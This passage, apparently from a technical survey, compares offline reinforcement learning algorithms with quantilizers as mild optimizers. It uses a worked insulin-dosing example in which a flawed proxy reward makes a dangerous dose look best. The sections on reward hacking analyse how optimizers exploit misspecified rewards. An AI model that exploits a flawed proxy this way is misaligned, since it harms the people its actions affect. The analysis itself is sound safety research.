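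Fujimoto and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simplified version that works with a table of states and actions. This version takes the maximum only over actions that the log contains for s′. If the environment is deterministic and the log records an action from every non-final state it reaches, the algorithm finds the best policy that takes only actions logged for the current state. From any logged state, this policy does at least as well as the behavior policy. One record per state-action pair is enough because the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a random environment, removing the error entirely may take infinitely many records, so the guarantee would not cover a hospital.

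### Adding a cloning penalty

BCQ needs a generative model and an adjustment network. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a much simpler anchor could match the best algorithms of the time. They took TD3, a successor to DDPG, and changed one line of code so that the actor maximizes:

average over logged pairs (s, a) of λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

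The first term is the usual objective, and the second is a behavior-cloning penalty, so the algorithm is called TD3+BC. It also rescales the state variables to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. TD3 already uses the lower of two value estimates, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this reduces overestimation even without the penalty.

The size of the Q-values depends on the units of the reward, while the penalty depends only on the actions. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value. Replacing 2.5 with 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but on some tasks performance began to fall at 1, which favors imitation, and at 4, which favors the Q-values.

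A short calculation shows how this anchor behaves. Suppose Q rises with the action at a constant slope g, and the logged actions in some state average m. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives:

π(s) = m + λg/2

The penalty sets no hard limit on how far the policy can move, so a steep enough error in the critic can pull it well outside the data. The penalty also anchors the policy to the average action in the data. If half the clinicians leave the infusion unchanged and half raise it by 4 units, the penalty pulls the policy toward an increase of 2, which none of them chose.

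TD3+BC penalizes only the actor. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a second penalty to the critic's target in an algorithm called ReBRAC:

r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − c (a′ − â′)²]

Here a′ is the policy's next action, â′ is the logged one, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the critic's estimate of actions that lead to states where the policy would depart from the data. An earlier framework, BRAC, penalized the actor and the critic with equal strength, while ReBRAC tunes the two strengths separately. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, larger training batches, and a form of normalization that helps prevent extreme extrapolation, so its improvement over TD3+BC does not come from the anchor alone.

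The BRAC experiments compared several distance measures, including KL divergence, and none was consistently best. Fujimoto and Gu likewise saw no fundamental reason to prefer one measure over another for reducing extrapolation error.

### Weighting logged actions by their advantage

With KL divergence, one can solve for the best anchored policy exactly. Write b(a|s) for the behavior policy and V(s) for its expected return from state s. The *advantage* of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the behavior policy's average. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, looked for the policy with the highest expected advantage whose average KL divergence from the behavior policy is at most ε. For a single state, the Lagrangian of this problem is:

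Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) + β [ε − Σ π(a|s) log (π(a|s)/b(a|s))] + ν [1 − Σ π(a|s)]

The multiplier β enforces the limit on KL divergence, and ν makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives:

A(s, a) − β log (π(a|s)/b(a|s)) − β − ν = 0

Solving for the policy, and collecting everything that does not depend on the action into a constant Z(s), gives:

π(a|s) = b(a|s) × exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

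The best policy is the behavior policy with each probability multiplied by an exponential function of the advantage. Maximizing the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the behavior policy gives the same solution, so the method is closely related to the penalty used in training language models. The multiplier β is also called the *temperature*.

Suppose clinicians raise a dose 10% of the time, with an advantage of 0.9, and otherwise keep it steady, with an advantage of −0.1. At a temperature of 1, the new policy raises the dose 23% of the time. At 0.3 it raises the dose 76% of the time, and at 0.1 it almost always does. A dose the clinicians never give has a probability of zero at any temperature.

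To train a network toward this solution, Peng and colleagues minimize the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the network's policy. This is equivalent to weighted cloning with w(s, a) = exp(A(s, a)/β). The algorithm can compute the objective from logged actions, so it needs no separate model of the behavior policy. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, because very large ones can destabilize training.

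Their algorithm, AWR, estimates advantages mainly from the returns that followed the logged actions, so it measures how good an action is if the *behavior* policy continues afterward. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) keeps the weighted cloning but trains a critic for the *current* policy with Bellman backups. This lets improvements build on one another but reintroduces some risk of extrapolation error, because the backups use the current policy's actions. The weighted cloning limits this risk by training the policy only on logged actions.

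Nair and colleagues wanted to continue training after the offline phase, but found that explicit models of the behavior policy became less accurate as new data arrived. This made the constraints too conservative and slowed improvement. Their algorithm, AWAC, avoids the problem because it doesn't use an explicit model of the behavior policy.

### Constraining only the support

Requiring a policy to stay near the behavior policy's probabilities can be too strict. If an agent chose its actions almost at random, its log may contain enough information to find an excellent policy, but a policy that stays close to random behavior will be poor. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues therefore proposed a *support constraint*, which forbids only actions whose probability under the behavior policy is below a threshold ε. The policy may always choose the best of the remaining actions.

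They also proved a bound that describes the trade-off. In slightly simplified form, the policy's expected loss compared with the best possible policy is at most:

γ/(1 − γ)² × [C × δ + α × (1 − γ)/γ]

δ measures the errors in single backups, C measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the states in the data, and α measures the loss from excluding good policies. Loosening the constraint lowers α and raises C. With γ = 0.95, the factor in front is 380, so the bound is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for predicting performance.

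Their algorithm, BEAR, enforces the constraint only roughly. It draws a few actions from the policy and a few from the data, then penalizes the policy if the two samples differ too much by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this relies on a property of small samples that researchers had found only by experiment. Their own algorithm, SPOT, estimates the behavior policy's density directly and trains the actor to maximize:

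average over logged states of Q(s, π(s)) + λ log b(π(s)|s)

Wu and colleagues started with a constraint that applied in every state. Because there can be infinitely many states, they replaced it with a constraint on the average, then turned that into this penalty. Both steps weaken the original idea. Averaging lets a policy take a very unlikely action in one state if it takes common ones elsewhere, and the penalty still favors more common actions within the support.

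*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the second point with a penalty that changes abruptly at the edge of the support. This makes the method more sensitive to small errors in the estimated density, which can put an action on the wrong side of the edge.

### A single dial

Han and colleagues showed that weighted cloning, KL penalties and support constraints can all come from one formula. They maximize the expected Q-value plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by β, while requiring the policy's actions to have an average log-probability of at least ε under the behavior policy. The solution is:

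π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/β) × b(a|s)^(λ/β)

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much weight the behavior policy's probabilities get. The table applies the formula with β = 1 to the earlier two-dose example, in which the clinicians raise the dose 10% of the time.

| λ | Type of constraint | Weight on each logged action | Chance of raising the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support only | exp(A/β) / b | 73% |
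| β/2 | Between support and KL | exp(A/β) / √b | 48% |
| β | KL, as in AWR and AWAC | exp(A/β) | 23% |
| 3β | Between KL and cloning | exp(A/β) × b² | 0.4% |

At λ = 0 the policy ignores how often the clinicians chose each dose. The formula alone would allow even doses they never gave, since any positive number, however small, raised to the power of zero is 1. The policy stays within the support because it is trained only on logged actions. Dividing by b also gives rare actions very large weights, so a few unusual records can have a strong influence.

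Han and colleagues call the high-λ end weighted behavior cloning, but as λ increases, the policy concentrates on the clinicians' most common action instead of matching how often they chose each one. In the last row, it raises the dose far less often than they do. No value of λ gives exact imitation unless all the actions look equally good.

The ACPO algorithm adjusts λ during training. λ rises when the policy's actions are too unlikely under a learned model of the behavior policy, and falls otherwise. In the ACPO experiments, λ usually rose at first, when the critic was unreliable, and declined later. This partly automates the choice of constraint, although the algorithm still requires a value for ε.

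### Learning values from logged actions only

Constraining the policy reduces extrapolation error, but the critic may still have to evaluate actions missing from the data. Kostrikov and colleagues designed *implicit Q-learning* (IQL) so that the critic never has to evaluate such actions. IQL replaces the maximum in the Bellman backup with a statistic called an *expectile*, which it computes from logged actions alone.

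The average of a set of numbers is the value m that minimizes the sum of squared differences from m. An expectile minimizes the same sum but weights the terms for numbers above m by τ and those for numbers below m by 1 − τ. It equals the average when τ = 0.5 and approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1. Suppose 90% of the logged actions in a state have a Q-value of 0 and 10% have a Q-value of 10.

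| τ | Expectile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 |

IQL alternates between fitting V(s) to an upper expectile of Q(s, a) over the logged actions and fitting Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′). Kostrikov and colleagues first considered taking the expectile of r + γQ(s′, a′) directly, but a high value could then come from a rare favorable outcome rather than a good action. In the two-step version, the Q update averages over outcomes, so the expectile raises V(s) only toward the values of better actions.

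As τ approaches 1, IQL provably recovers the best values possible with actions in the data's support. In practice, users choose a lower τ, typically 0.7 according to *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which gives less weight to rare good actions. In the example above, a good action in 10% of the records raises the estimate only from 1.0 to 2.1.

IQL then derives a policy from these values by weighted cloning, with the same exponential weights as AWR. It therefore learns values under something like a support constraint but chooses actions under something like a KL constraint. The policy does not influence the value estimates, which makes training more stable but also means the learned values may describe a better policy than the one the algorithm produces.

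### More expressive models of behavior

Many algorithms represent a policy as a bell curve around a single action. If clinicians either leave a dose unchanged or raise it by 4 units, a bell curve fitted to their choices may be highest near an increase of 2 units, which none of them chose. Weighted cloning does not prevent this, because the curve has only one peak even when the weights are correct.

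Newer generative models can represent such divided behavior. A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until an action remains. A *flow model* moves random noise toward an action along a learned path. With either model, the anchor can consist of two separate clusters, so a policy can stay near the data without staying near its average.

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a diffusion model to estimate how likely the behavior policy is to take an action, because the type of model used in BCQ and SPOT had considerable errors. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* uses a flow model as the policy and guides it toward the better logged actions with IQL's advantages. The policy generates an action in one step, which avoids the repeated computation that makes many diffusion policies slow.

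These models change which actions count as close to the data, but they don't determine how strongly the algorithm should keep the policy close to it. A more accurate model can also reproduce harmful behavior that a cruder one would have captured less clearly.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves the actor alone and makes the critic pessimistic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's training objective that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favors and raises those of actions in the log. In the version that is easiest to analyze, the critic minimizes:

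α × [average Q under π − average Q under b] + ½ × average over the log of (Q − target)²

Suppose the critic can assign any value to each action. Setting the derivative for a single action to zero gives:

Q(s, a) = target − α × [π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1]

The density ratio determines the reduction. In the earlier example, the anchor raises the dose 1% of the time and the policy does so half the time. The ratio is 50, so the Q-value for raising the dose falls by 49α, while the Q-value for keeping it steady rises by about 0.5α. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the reduction is 24.3α, which is α times the chi-squared divergence. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states this relationship. Later Q-values are also too low, so the reductions add up over time.

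CQL therefore underestimates the policy's average value, though not necessarily the value of every action. The practical version penalizes the gap between a soft maximum over all Q-values and the Q-values of the logged actions, so it lowers the Q-value of any action that looks unusually good. This takes fewer than twenty extra lines of code and requires no model of the behavior policy.

The estimate is a true lower bound only if α is large enough to outweigh the errors caused by limited data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues note that a smaller α suffices with more data, and an extremely small one would suffice with unlimited data. If designers reduce α accordingly, the anchor weakens as the dataset grows.

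### Pessimism with guarantees

VI-LCB (value iteration with a lower confidence bound) makes this dependence on data explicit. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced it, and *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as ordinary value iteration with a penalty for poorly covered actions. In outline, each update is:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + γ × estimated value of the next state − penalty(s, a)

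VI-LCB's penalty shrinks as the log contains more examples of the action in that state. Online exploration algorithms often add a similar term to encourage an agent to try unfamiliar actions, so VI-LCB essentially reverses the sign of that term.

Suppose one dose has an average reward of 0.6 over 1,000 records and another has 0.8 over four. If the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of records, the lower bounds are about 0.57 and 0.30, so the algorithm picks the first dose. If the second dose still averages 0.8 after 100 records, its bound rises to 0.70 and the algorithm switches. The second dose could still be rare relative to the first, because the penalty depends on each dose's number of records, not its share of the data. A KL penalty with a fixed β would continue to favor common doses however large the dataset became.

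The survey reports that methods of this type can use a limited log as efficiently as possible, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The amount of data they need depends on how well the log covers one good policy, and the log does not have to cover every alternative. But *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* also analyzes simple one-step problems in which pessimism learns more slowly than picking the most frequently logged action, as can happen when the data come mostly from an expert.

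Counting records is impractical when states are as detailed as a patient's medical history. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead describes a game in which a policy moves first and a critic responds. Given the policy π, the critic chooses a value function f that minimizes:

average over the log of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)] + β × (how badly f violates the Bellman equation for π)

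Here f(s, π) is the average value of the policy's actions in state s, and β sets how closely the critic must fit the data. The first term compares the policy with the logged actions. The critic minimizes this term, and the policy then maximizes it.

A policy that imitates the logged data scores zero here under any critic, so the highest-scoring policy must score at least zero. If that policy's true value function is among the possible critics, the policy must also score at least zero under its true values, because the true value function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly and the critic is chosen as the worst case. Ignoring sampling error, the policy is therefore at least as good as the behavior policy for any β ≥ 0.

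The argument allows the policy to move away from the logged behavior wherever even a pessimistic reading of the data supports doing so. Its guarantee covers only the logged reward.

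## Do these algorithms count as mild optimizers?

A quantilizer limits hidden harm because it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. An offline algorithm that capped action probabilities in the same way relative to the behavior policy would have the same guarantee. Most offline algorithms stay near their data in some other way, and a small example shows how much this difference matters.

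### One decision under several anchors

Suppose that clinicians choose among four changes in insulin dose for a patient with high blood glucose, and that the proxy reward is correct for all of them except the largest increase. The reward for that increase is too high because it leaves out the danger of very low glucose.

| Change in insulin (units per hour) | Clinicians' probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
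|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| +2 | 9.9% | 3 | 3 |
| +5 | 0.1% | 10 | −100 |

Imitating the clinicians earns an average true reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.099 × 3 − 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.40. The increase of 5 units has a hidden cost of 110, so the clinicians' expected hidden cost is 0.001 × 110 = 0.11.

The two largest increases make up exactly the top 10% of the clinicians' choices. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore makes both ten times as likely, choosing +2 with probability 99% and +5 with probability 1%. Its true reward is 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 100 = 1.97. Its expected hidden cost is 0.01 × 110 = 1.1, which equals 0.11/0.1, the most the theorem allows.

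| Rule | Chance of +5 | Largest density ratio | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.1% | 1 | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 10 | 3.07 | 1.97 |
| Best of ten samples | 1% | 10 | 2.71 | 1.62 |
| KL weighting, temperature 5 | 0.5% | 5.4 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| KL weighting, temperature 1 | 79% | 791 | 8.34 | −78.6 |
| Maximizer within the support | 100% | 1,000 | 10 | −100 |

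BCQ with ten candidates and no adjustment network would act like best-of-ten sampling. The KL rows use the formula behind AWR and AWAC, which multiplies each probability by an exponential function of the score.

In this example, KL weighting does worse than imitation at every temperature. At a temperature of 5 it chooses +5 less often than the quantilizer does, but it also chooses +2 only 13% of the time. This is because KL weighting depends on the size of a score, while a quantilizer depends only on its rank. The largest overestimates therefore override a KL anchor most easily. If the proxy gave the largest increase a score of 4 instead of 10, KL weighting at a temperature of 1 would choose it 0.9% of the time instead of 79%, while the quantilizer would choose it 1% of the time in both cases.

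The example is harsh, because the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of about −0.18 under the reference policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when that correlation is positive. If the true reward for +5 were −30, the correlation would be about 0.21. KL weighting could then beat imitation, but even at the best temperature it would raise the true reward only from 1.467 to 1.474, while the 0.1-quantilizer would earn 2.67.

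### Staying within the data

The maximizer in the last row always stays within the support of the clinicians' choices. A quantilizer becomes this maximizer as q approaches zero, and in the example q = 0.001 is already small enough. Maximizing with only a support constraint is therefore the least mild form of quantilization.

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked the apples. A support-constrained maximizer searches the whole heap for the highest-scoring apple, so it is safe only if every apple that might score highest is good.

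*Embedded Agency* also warns that tuning a quantilizer can seem to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly. In the insulin example, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the proxy reward from 3.07 to 3.70, which would look like progress to designers who watched only the proxy, but it lowers the true reward from 1.97 to −7.3.

If the constraint also excluded actions with a probability below 1%, the maximizer could not choose +5. It would choose +2 every time and earn a true reward of 3, the highest possible. If the list of actions is finite, a threshold of ε also caps the density ratio at 1/ε, because no action can have a probability above 1. This makes the rule mild in the quantilizer's sense, although the cap may be loose. For example, a threshold of 0.05% would allow the dangerous dose.

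The cap disappears when doses can vary continuously, because any exact dose then has a base probability of zero. This affects TD3+BC and SPOT, whose actors output a single action. Their anchors can still help if harm changes smoothly with the action, since an increase of 2.01 units is then probably about as safe as an increase of 2. But a quantilizer does not need this assumption about the hidden costs.

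### Penalties and caps

Giving each anchor the same budget makes the comparison more even. The 0.1-quantilizer takes each of its two actions ten times as often as the clinicians do, so its KL divergence from them is log 10 ≈ 2.30 and its chi-squared divergence is 10 − 1 = 9. Suppose an agent chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward within one of these limits.

| Limit | Chance of +5 | True reward |
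|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 1% | 1.97 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | 6% | −3.4 |
| KL divergence at most 2.30 | 42% | −40.5 |
| Support only | 100% | −100 |

The chi-squared limit does provide a guarantee, but a weaker one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with P as the new policy, D as the base distribution and c as the hidden cost:

expected cost under P ≤ √[(1 + χ²) × average of c² under D]

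The cost is squared, so rare disasters count for much more. The limit here is √(10 × 12.1) = 11, ten times the quantilizer's limit of 1.1.

CQL should be grouped with the chi-squared limit because it reduces values in proportion to that divergence. Kumar and colleagues prove this for the version in which the critic lowers the values of the current policy's actions. The practical version uses a soft maximum, which only approximates this. Both versions penalize large density ratios but don't rule them out.

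If the scores have a known range Δ, exponential weighting at temperature β caps the density ratio at e^(Δ/β). The proxy rewards in the example span 9 points, so a guaranteed cap of 10 requires a temperature of about 3.9. At that temperature the true reward is only 0.75, because exponential weighting uses the allowed density ratio much less efficiently than a quantilizer does.

AWR has a tighter cap on the density ratio, as a side effect of a measure meant to keep training stable. Peng and colleagues limited the size of its weights, so the density ratio can't exceed the largest permitted weight divided by the average weight. If no weight may exceed 10, the chance of +5 at a temperature of 1 falls from 79% to 0.8%, and the true reward rises from −78.6 to 1.28. The weight limit can therefore matter more for safety than the choice of divergence.

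The formula from Han and colleagues covers the same range. At a temperature of 1, its support-only setting chooses +5 in 99.9% of cases. Its λ = 3β setting, near the cloning end, chooses +5 in 0.003% of cases but leaves the dose unchanged in 73%. The true reward of that setting is 1.29, slightly less than imitation's.

The table below matches the main algorithms with these rules. It assumes that each has learned the behavior policy accurately.

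| Algorithm | Closest rule | Limit on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Quantilizer with q = 1 | 1 |
| Filtered behavior cloning | Quantilizer over trajectories | 1/q per trajectory, if nothing is random |
| BCQ with n candidates, no adjustment | Best of n samples | n per decision |
| AWR, AWAC, policy step of IQL | Exponential weighting | e^(Δ/β), or less if weights have a cap |
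| CQL | Chi-squared penalty | None, but large ratios are costly |
| BEAR and other support constraints | Maximizer within the support | 1/ε with a finite list of actions |
| TD3+BC, SPOT | One action near the data | None for continuous actions |

### Filtered cloning as a quantilizer

Filtered behavior cloning comes closest to Taylor's definition. If the log contains 1,000 courses of treatment and the algorithm keeps the best 100, each remaining course becomes ten times as common as before. This tenfold cap applies to whole trajectories, so it also covers harm caused by a combination of actions.

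However, the algorithm trains a policy that reacts to each state, which can produce trajectories at different rates from those in the filtered log. A perfect clone that can see the full history reproduces the filtered log exactly in a deterministic environment, but may exceed the cap in a random one.

Suppose a patient's record can make the top group only if the clinicians first make a rare choice, which they do 10% of the time. After that, 90% of patients have good luck and their records qualify. The other 10% have bad luck, and their records qualify only if the clinicians make a second rare choice, which also has a probability of 10%. About 9.1% of all records qualify, so a true quantilizer would make no course of treatment more than 11 times as likely as it was under the clinicians. However, all qualifying records contain the first choice, and those with bad luck also contain the second.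 A policy cloned from these records therefore always makes both choices when the patient has bad luck, which is 100 times as often as the clinicians did.

### Caps that multiply over time

The other algorithms apply their rules separately at each step. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the density ratio:

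P(trajectory under π) / P(trajectory under b) = product over t of π(aₜ|sₜ)/b(aₜ|sₜ)

A cap of 1/q at each step gives the same limit of (1/q)ᵀ over T steps as repeated quantilizing. An agent that ranks actions by their Q-values could get near this limit without combining the wrong actions by coincidence, because it looks ahead to its own later choices.

Suppose a flaw in the proxy gives an enormous reward for five particular actions in a row, each of which has a probability of 10% under the behavior policy. People would complete the sequence once in 100,000 attempts. At the fifth step, the final action makes up the top 10%, so an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 always takes it. This gives the fourth action a very high Q-value, so the agent always takes that too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier action. The agent therefore completes the sequence every time, which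 is (1/q)⁵ = 100,000 times as often as people would. A quantilizer over whole sequences with the same q would complete it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

Keeping the total within a reasonable limit requires a tight cap on each step. If a 100-step trajectory can become at most ten times as likely, the cap per step must be about 1.023, or q ≈ 0.977. In the insulin example, optimizing under this cap would raise the average true reward per decision from 1.397 to 1.406. Standard simulated tasks for walking robots last up to 1,000 steps, so the same limit would require a cap of about 1.002.

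Quantilizing whole sequences uses the allowance better, but it gives a lower average score than quantilizing each round with the same q. For example, if there are two rounds, each with a score between 0 and 1 and a uniform base distribution, quantilizing each round with q = 1/8 gives an average total of 1.875 and makes some pairs of scores 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair with the same q gives an average total of 1.67 and makes no pair more than eight times as likely.

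### Are missing data and a wrong objective the same problem?

Even an anchor with the right mathematical form may protect against missing data but not against a wrong objective. Still, there is a good case for treating the two as one problem. Carey points out that planning researchers independently rediscovered quantilization. Their planner scored actions with a learned world model, so the errors came from the model rather than the stated goal.

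One can also write both as the kind of game that Taylor's theorem describes, with a policy π, a proxy reward U and an adversary that picks the hidden cost c:

maximize over π the minimum over c of [average of U − c under π]

The two problems differ in which costs the adversary may choose. Taylor's game limits the average cost under the base distribution to k, so a given cost uses up more of the limit on a common action than on a rare one, and none of it on an action that never occurs. An offline algorithm with unlimited data knows the logged reward of every action in the support, so its adversary can place costs only outside the support. This is Taylor's game with k = 0. Maximizing within the support is the right strategy for that game, and it assumes that the logged behavior has no hidden costs.

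Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a property that makes the offline version precise. They consider every reward function that agrees with the logged one on the data and takes any values from −R to 1 elsewhere. An algorithm is *R-admissible* if, with high probability, its policy does almost as well under each of these rewards as any policy the data cover, with the gap shrinking to zero as the dataset grows. They prove that many pessimistic algorithms are admissible, including VI-LCB and the game between a policy and a critic described earlier.

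One of the permitted reward functions equals the logged reward on the data and is strongly negative everywhere else. An admissible algorithm has to do well under this function too, so its policy will rarely leave the data, even after many steps. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and use it to explain why some offline policies behave well even when the logged rewards are wrong.

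Admissibility protects against missing data, but in the insulin example it requires the algorithm to exploit the flaw in the proxy. The clinicians sometimes choose each of the four changes, so every permitted reward function agrees with the proxy on all of them. Always choosing +5 is covered by the data and earns a proxy reward of 10. With enough data, an admissible algorithm must earn almost as much, which it can do only by choosing +5 nearly every time.

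More data can even lower the true reward. Suppose VI-LCB subtracts 10/√n from an action's average proxy reward, where n is the number of records of that action. A log of 1,000 decisions would contain about one increase of 5 units and 99 increases of 2 units. The lower bounds are 10 − 10 = 0 for +5 and 3 − 1.0 = 2.0 for +2, so the algorithm chooses +2 and gets a true reward of 3. With 10,000 decisions, the bounds are 6.8 and 2.7, so it chooses +5 and gets −100. The extra records shrink the penalty for uncertainty about the proxy reward, but they don't correct the proxy's error. In Taylor's game, they would not justify any less caution, because k does not depend on the number of records.

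Li and colleagues recognize this kind of case. Their guarantee for wrong rewards requires a *positive data bias*, which roughly means that any policy that stays within the data and scores well on the logged reward also does well on the true one. This can fail even when imitation works, for example when an expert occasionally takes very bad actions. If the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will probably stay within them too. Designers could filter out unsafe states in advance, but only if they knew which ones were unsafe. With a quantilizer, they need only assume that very bad actions are rare and not too harmful on average.

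Laidlaw and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning and their own setting "fundamentally different". They seem right about the guarantees but somewhat overstate the practical difference. In their traffic simulator, the policy that exploits the proxy makes cars stop indefinitely on highway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The proxy stops correlating with the true reward in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches, so an anchor meant to handle missing data may also keep a policy away from many of the situations where the objective is wrong. Their remedy penalizes chi-squared divergence, which also appears in the analysis of CQL, though they apply it to occupancy measures instead of individual actions.

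The distinction is also less sharp when the reward is learned. A reward model trained on people's ratings may be accurate for behavior the raters saw often and wrong for behavior they hardly saw. More ratings of the rare behavior could correct the model, so the wrong objective is partly a problem of missing data, which is not true of a handwritten reward.

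## How far can an anchored policy improve on its data?

An anchored policy is worth using only if it does better than plain imitation. Offline reinforcement learning experiments have often measured this gain on tasks where the logged reward is the true one. The results range from no gain to a policy that succeeds 95% of the time after learning from random behavior that succeeds 3% of the time.

### The best policy that the data cover

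Guarantees for pessimistic algorithms such as VI-LCB compare the learned policy with the best policy that the data cover. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* measures coverage with the *single-policy concentrability coefficient*, which compares a policy's occupancy measure μ with the log:

C = maximum over all (s, a) of [μ(s, a) for the policy] / [share of (s, a) in the log]

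C is 1 if the policy visits the same states and actions as the log in the same proportions, and infinite if the policy ever does something the log does not contain.

For a single decision with A possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1, picking the action with the highest lower bound falls short of the best action by at most the following amount, with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

2 × √(C × log(2A/δ) / N)

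N is the number of records, which must not be too small. Suppose the best of sixteen insulin changes makes up 10% of the records, so C = 10. With δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.18 after 10,000 records and 0.018 after a million. If the best change makes up 0.1% of the records, it takes a million records to bring the limit down to 0.18.

This formula does not include the clinicians' average performance. A log of mostly poor decisions is as useful as a log of excellent ones if both contain the best decision equally often, so an anchored policy can in principle be far better than its data.

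C is also a density ratio, the quantity that a quantilizer keeps below 1/q. By the same inequality as in Taylor's theorem, a policy with coefficient C has an average hidden cost per step of at most C times the average in the log. C therefore limits the hidden harm a policy can do, as well as determining how much data it takes to learn the policy. More records reduce the shortfall but not C.

These guarantees are too loose to predict the gain on a real task. For tasks with many steps, the bound also grows with the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)⁵, both under the square root. With γ = 0.95, 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is 3.2 million before taking the square root. The best known lower bound for any algorithm still contains 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 8,000.

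### Plans that nobody demonstrated

The data can cover a policy that nobody followed from start to finish. Suppose a log contains two patients whose states match at the start and again on the second day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | Drug A, reward 5 | Drug C, reward 1 | 6 |
| Patient 2 | Drug B, reward 1 | Drug D, reward 5 | 6 |

A clone chooses each day's drug at random and earns 6 on average. Filtering doesn't help, because both records have the same return. An algorithm that learns Q-values works backward from the second day, when drug D is worth 5 and drug C is worth 1. So on the first day, drug A is worth 5 + 5 = 10 and drug B is worth 1 + 5 = 6. The algorithm chooses A followed by D and earns 10.

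Each step of this stitched plan is in the log. A and D each make up half of the plan's steps and a quarter of the log's, so C is only 2. But no patient received A followed by D. If the treatment lasted ten days and the two patients' states matched every morning, their two records would allow 1,024 plans, and the patients would have received only two of them.

This matters if A and D are dangerous together. If the state records that A is still in the patient's blood, the two patients are in different states on the second day. The log then contains no evidence about giving D after A, and an anchored algorithm should avoid it. If the state leaves this out, the algorithm will combine the drugs, and nothing in the data will indicate the danger. The safety of stitching therefore depends on how complete the state description is. In practice, a neural network may also treat two slightly different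 states as the same.

Stitching can extend even perfect demonstrations. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot trained only on demonstrations of single objects being picked up and placed. It can join two such movements to rearrange two objects, although no demonstration contains both movements.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested their algorithm, IQL, in a small U-shaped maze, using data from one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A method that evaluates the behavior policy and improves on it only once found a poor route, because the random trajectories made states far from the goal look almost worthless. IQL found a much better route because it passed the value of the goal back through the better actions.

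### Scores on the standard benchmark

For several years, most researchers compared offline algorithms on D4RL, a collection of datasets in which a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The averages below come from a 2021 comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues. Each of the first three rows covers three simulated walking robots. The last row covers six mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, where the data contain few or no good routes from start to goal.

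| Source of the data | Cloning | Cloning the best 10% | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partly trained policy | 57 | 58 | 64 | 58 | 64 |
| Everything a learning agent tried | 27 | 60 | 62 | 73 | 71 |
| Half partly trained, half expert | 72 | 104 | 100 | 102 | 96 |
| Maze routes | 17 | 22 | 27 | 51 | 63 |

When a single mediocre policy produced the data, even the best algorithms improved on cloning by only 7 points. The gains are much larger when the data mixes good and bad behavior, because an algorithm can raise its score by imitating the good part. Filtered cloning does this without learning Q-values and comes close to the other methods on the walking robots. In the mazes it gains little over cloning, since there are hardly any complete good routes to select. On the two largest mazes it averages 3, while IQL averages 44.

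Fujimoto and Gu ran a separate comparison, and their scores are not directly comparable with the others. On data from random behavior, TD3+BC averaged about 8 and behavior cloning about 4. Random movements may eventually include every step of a good gait, but they reach the middle of a good stride so rarely that C would be enormous. On expert data from two of the three robots, the two methods scored within a point of each other, since there was little left to improve.

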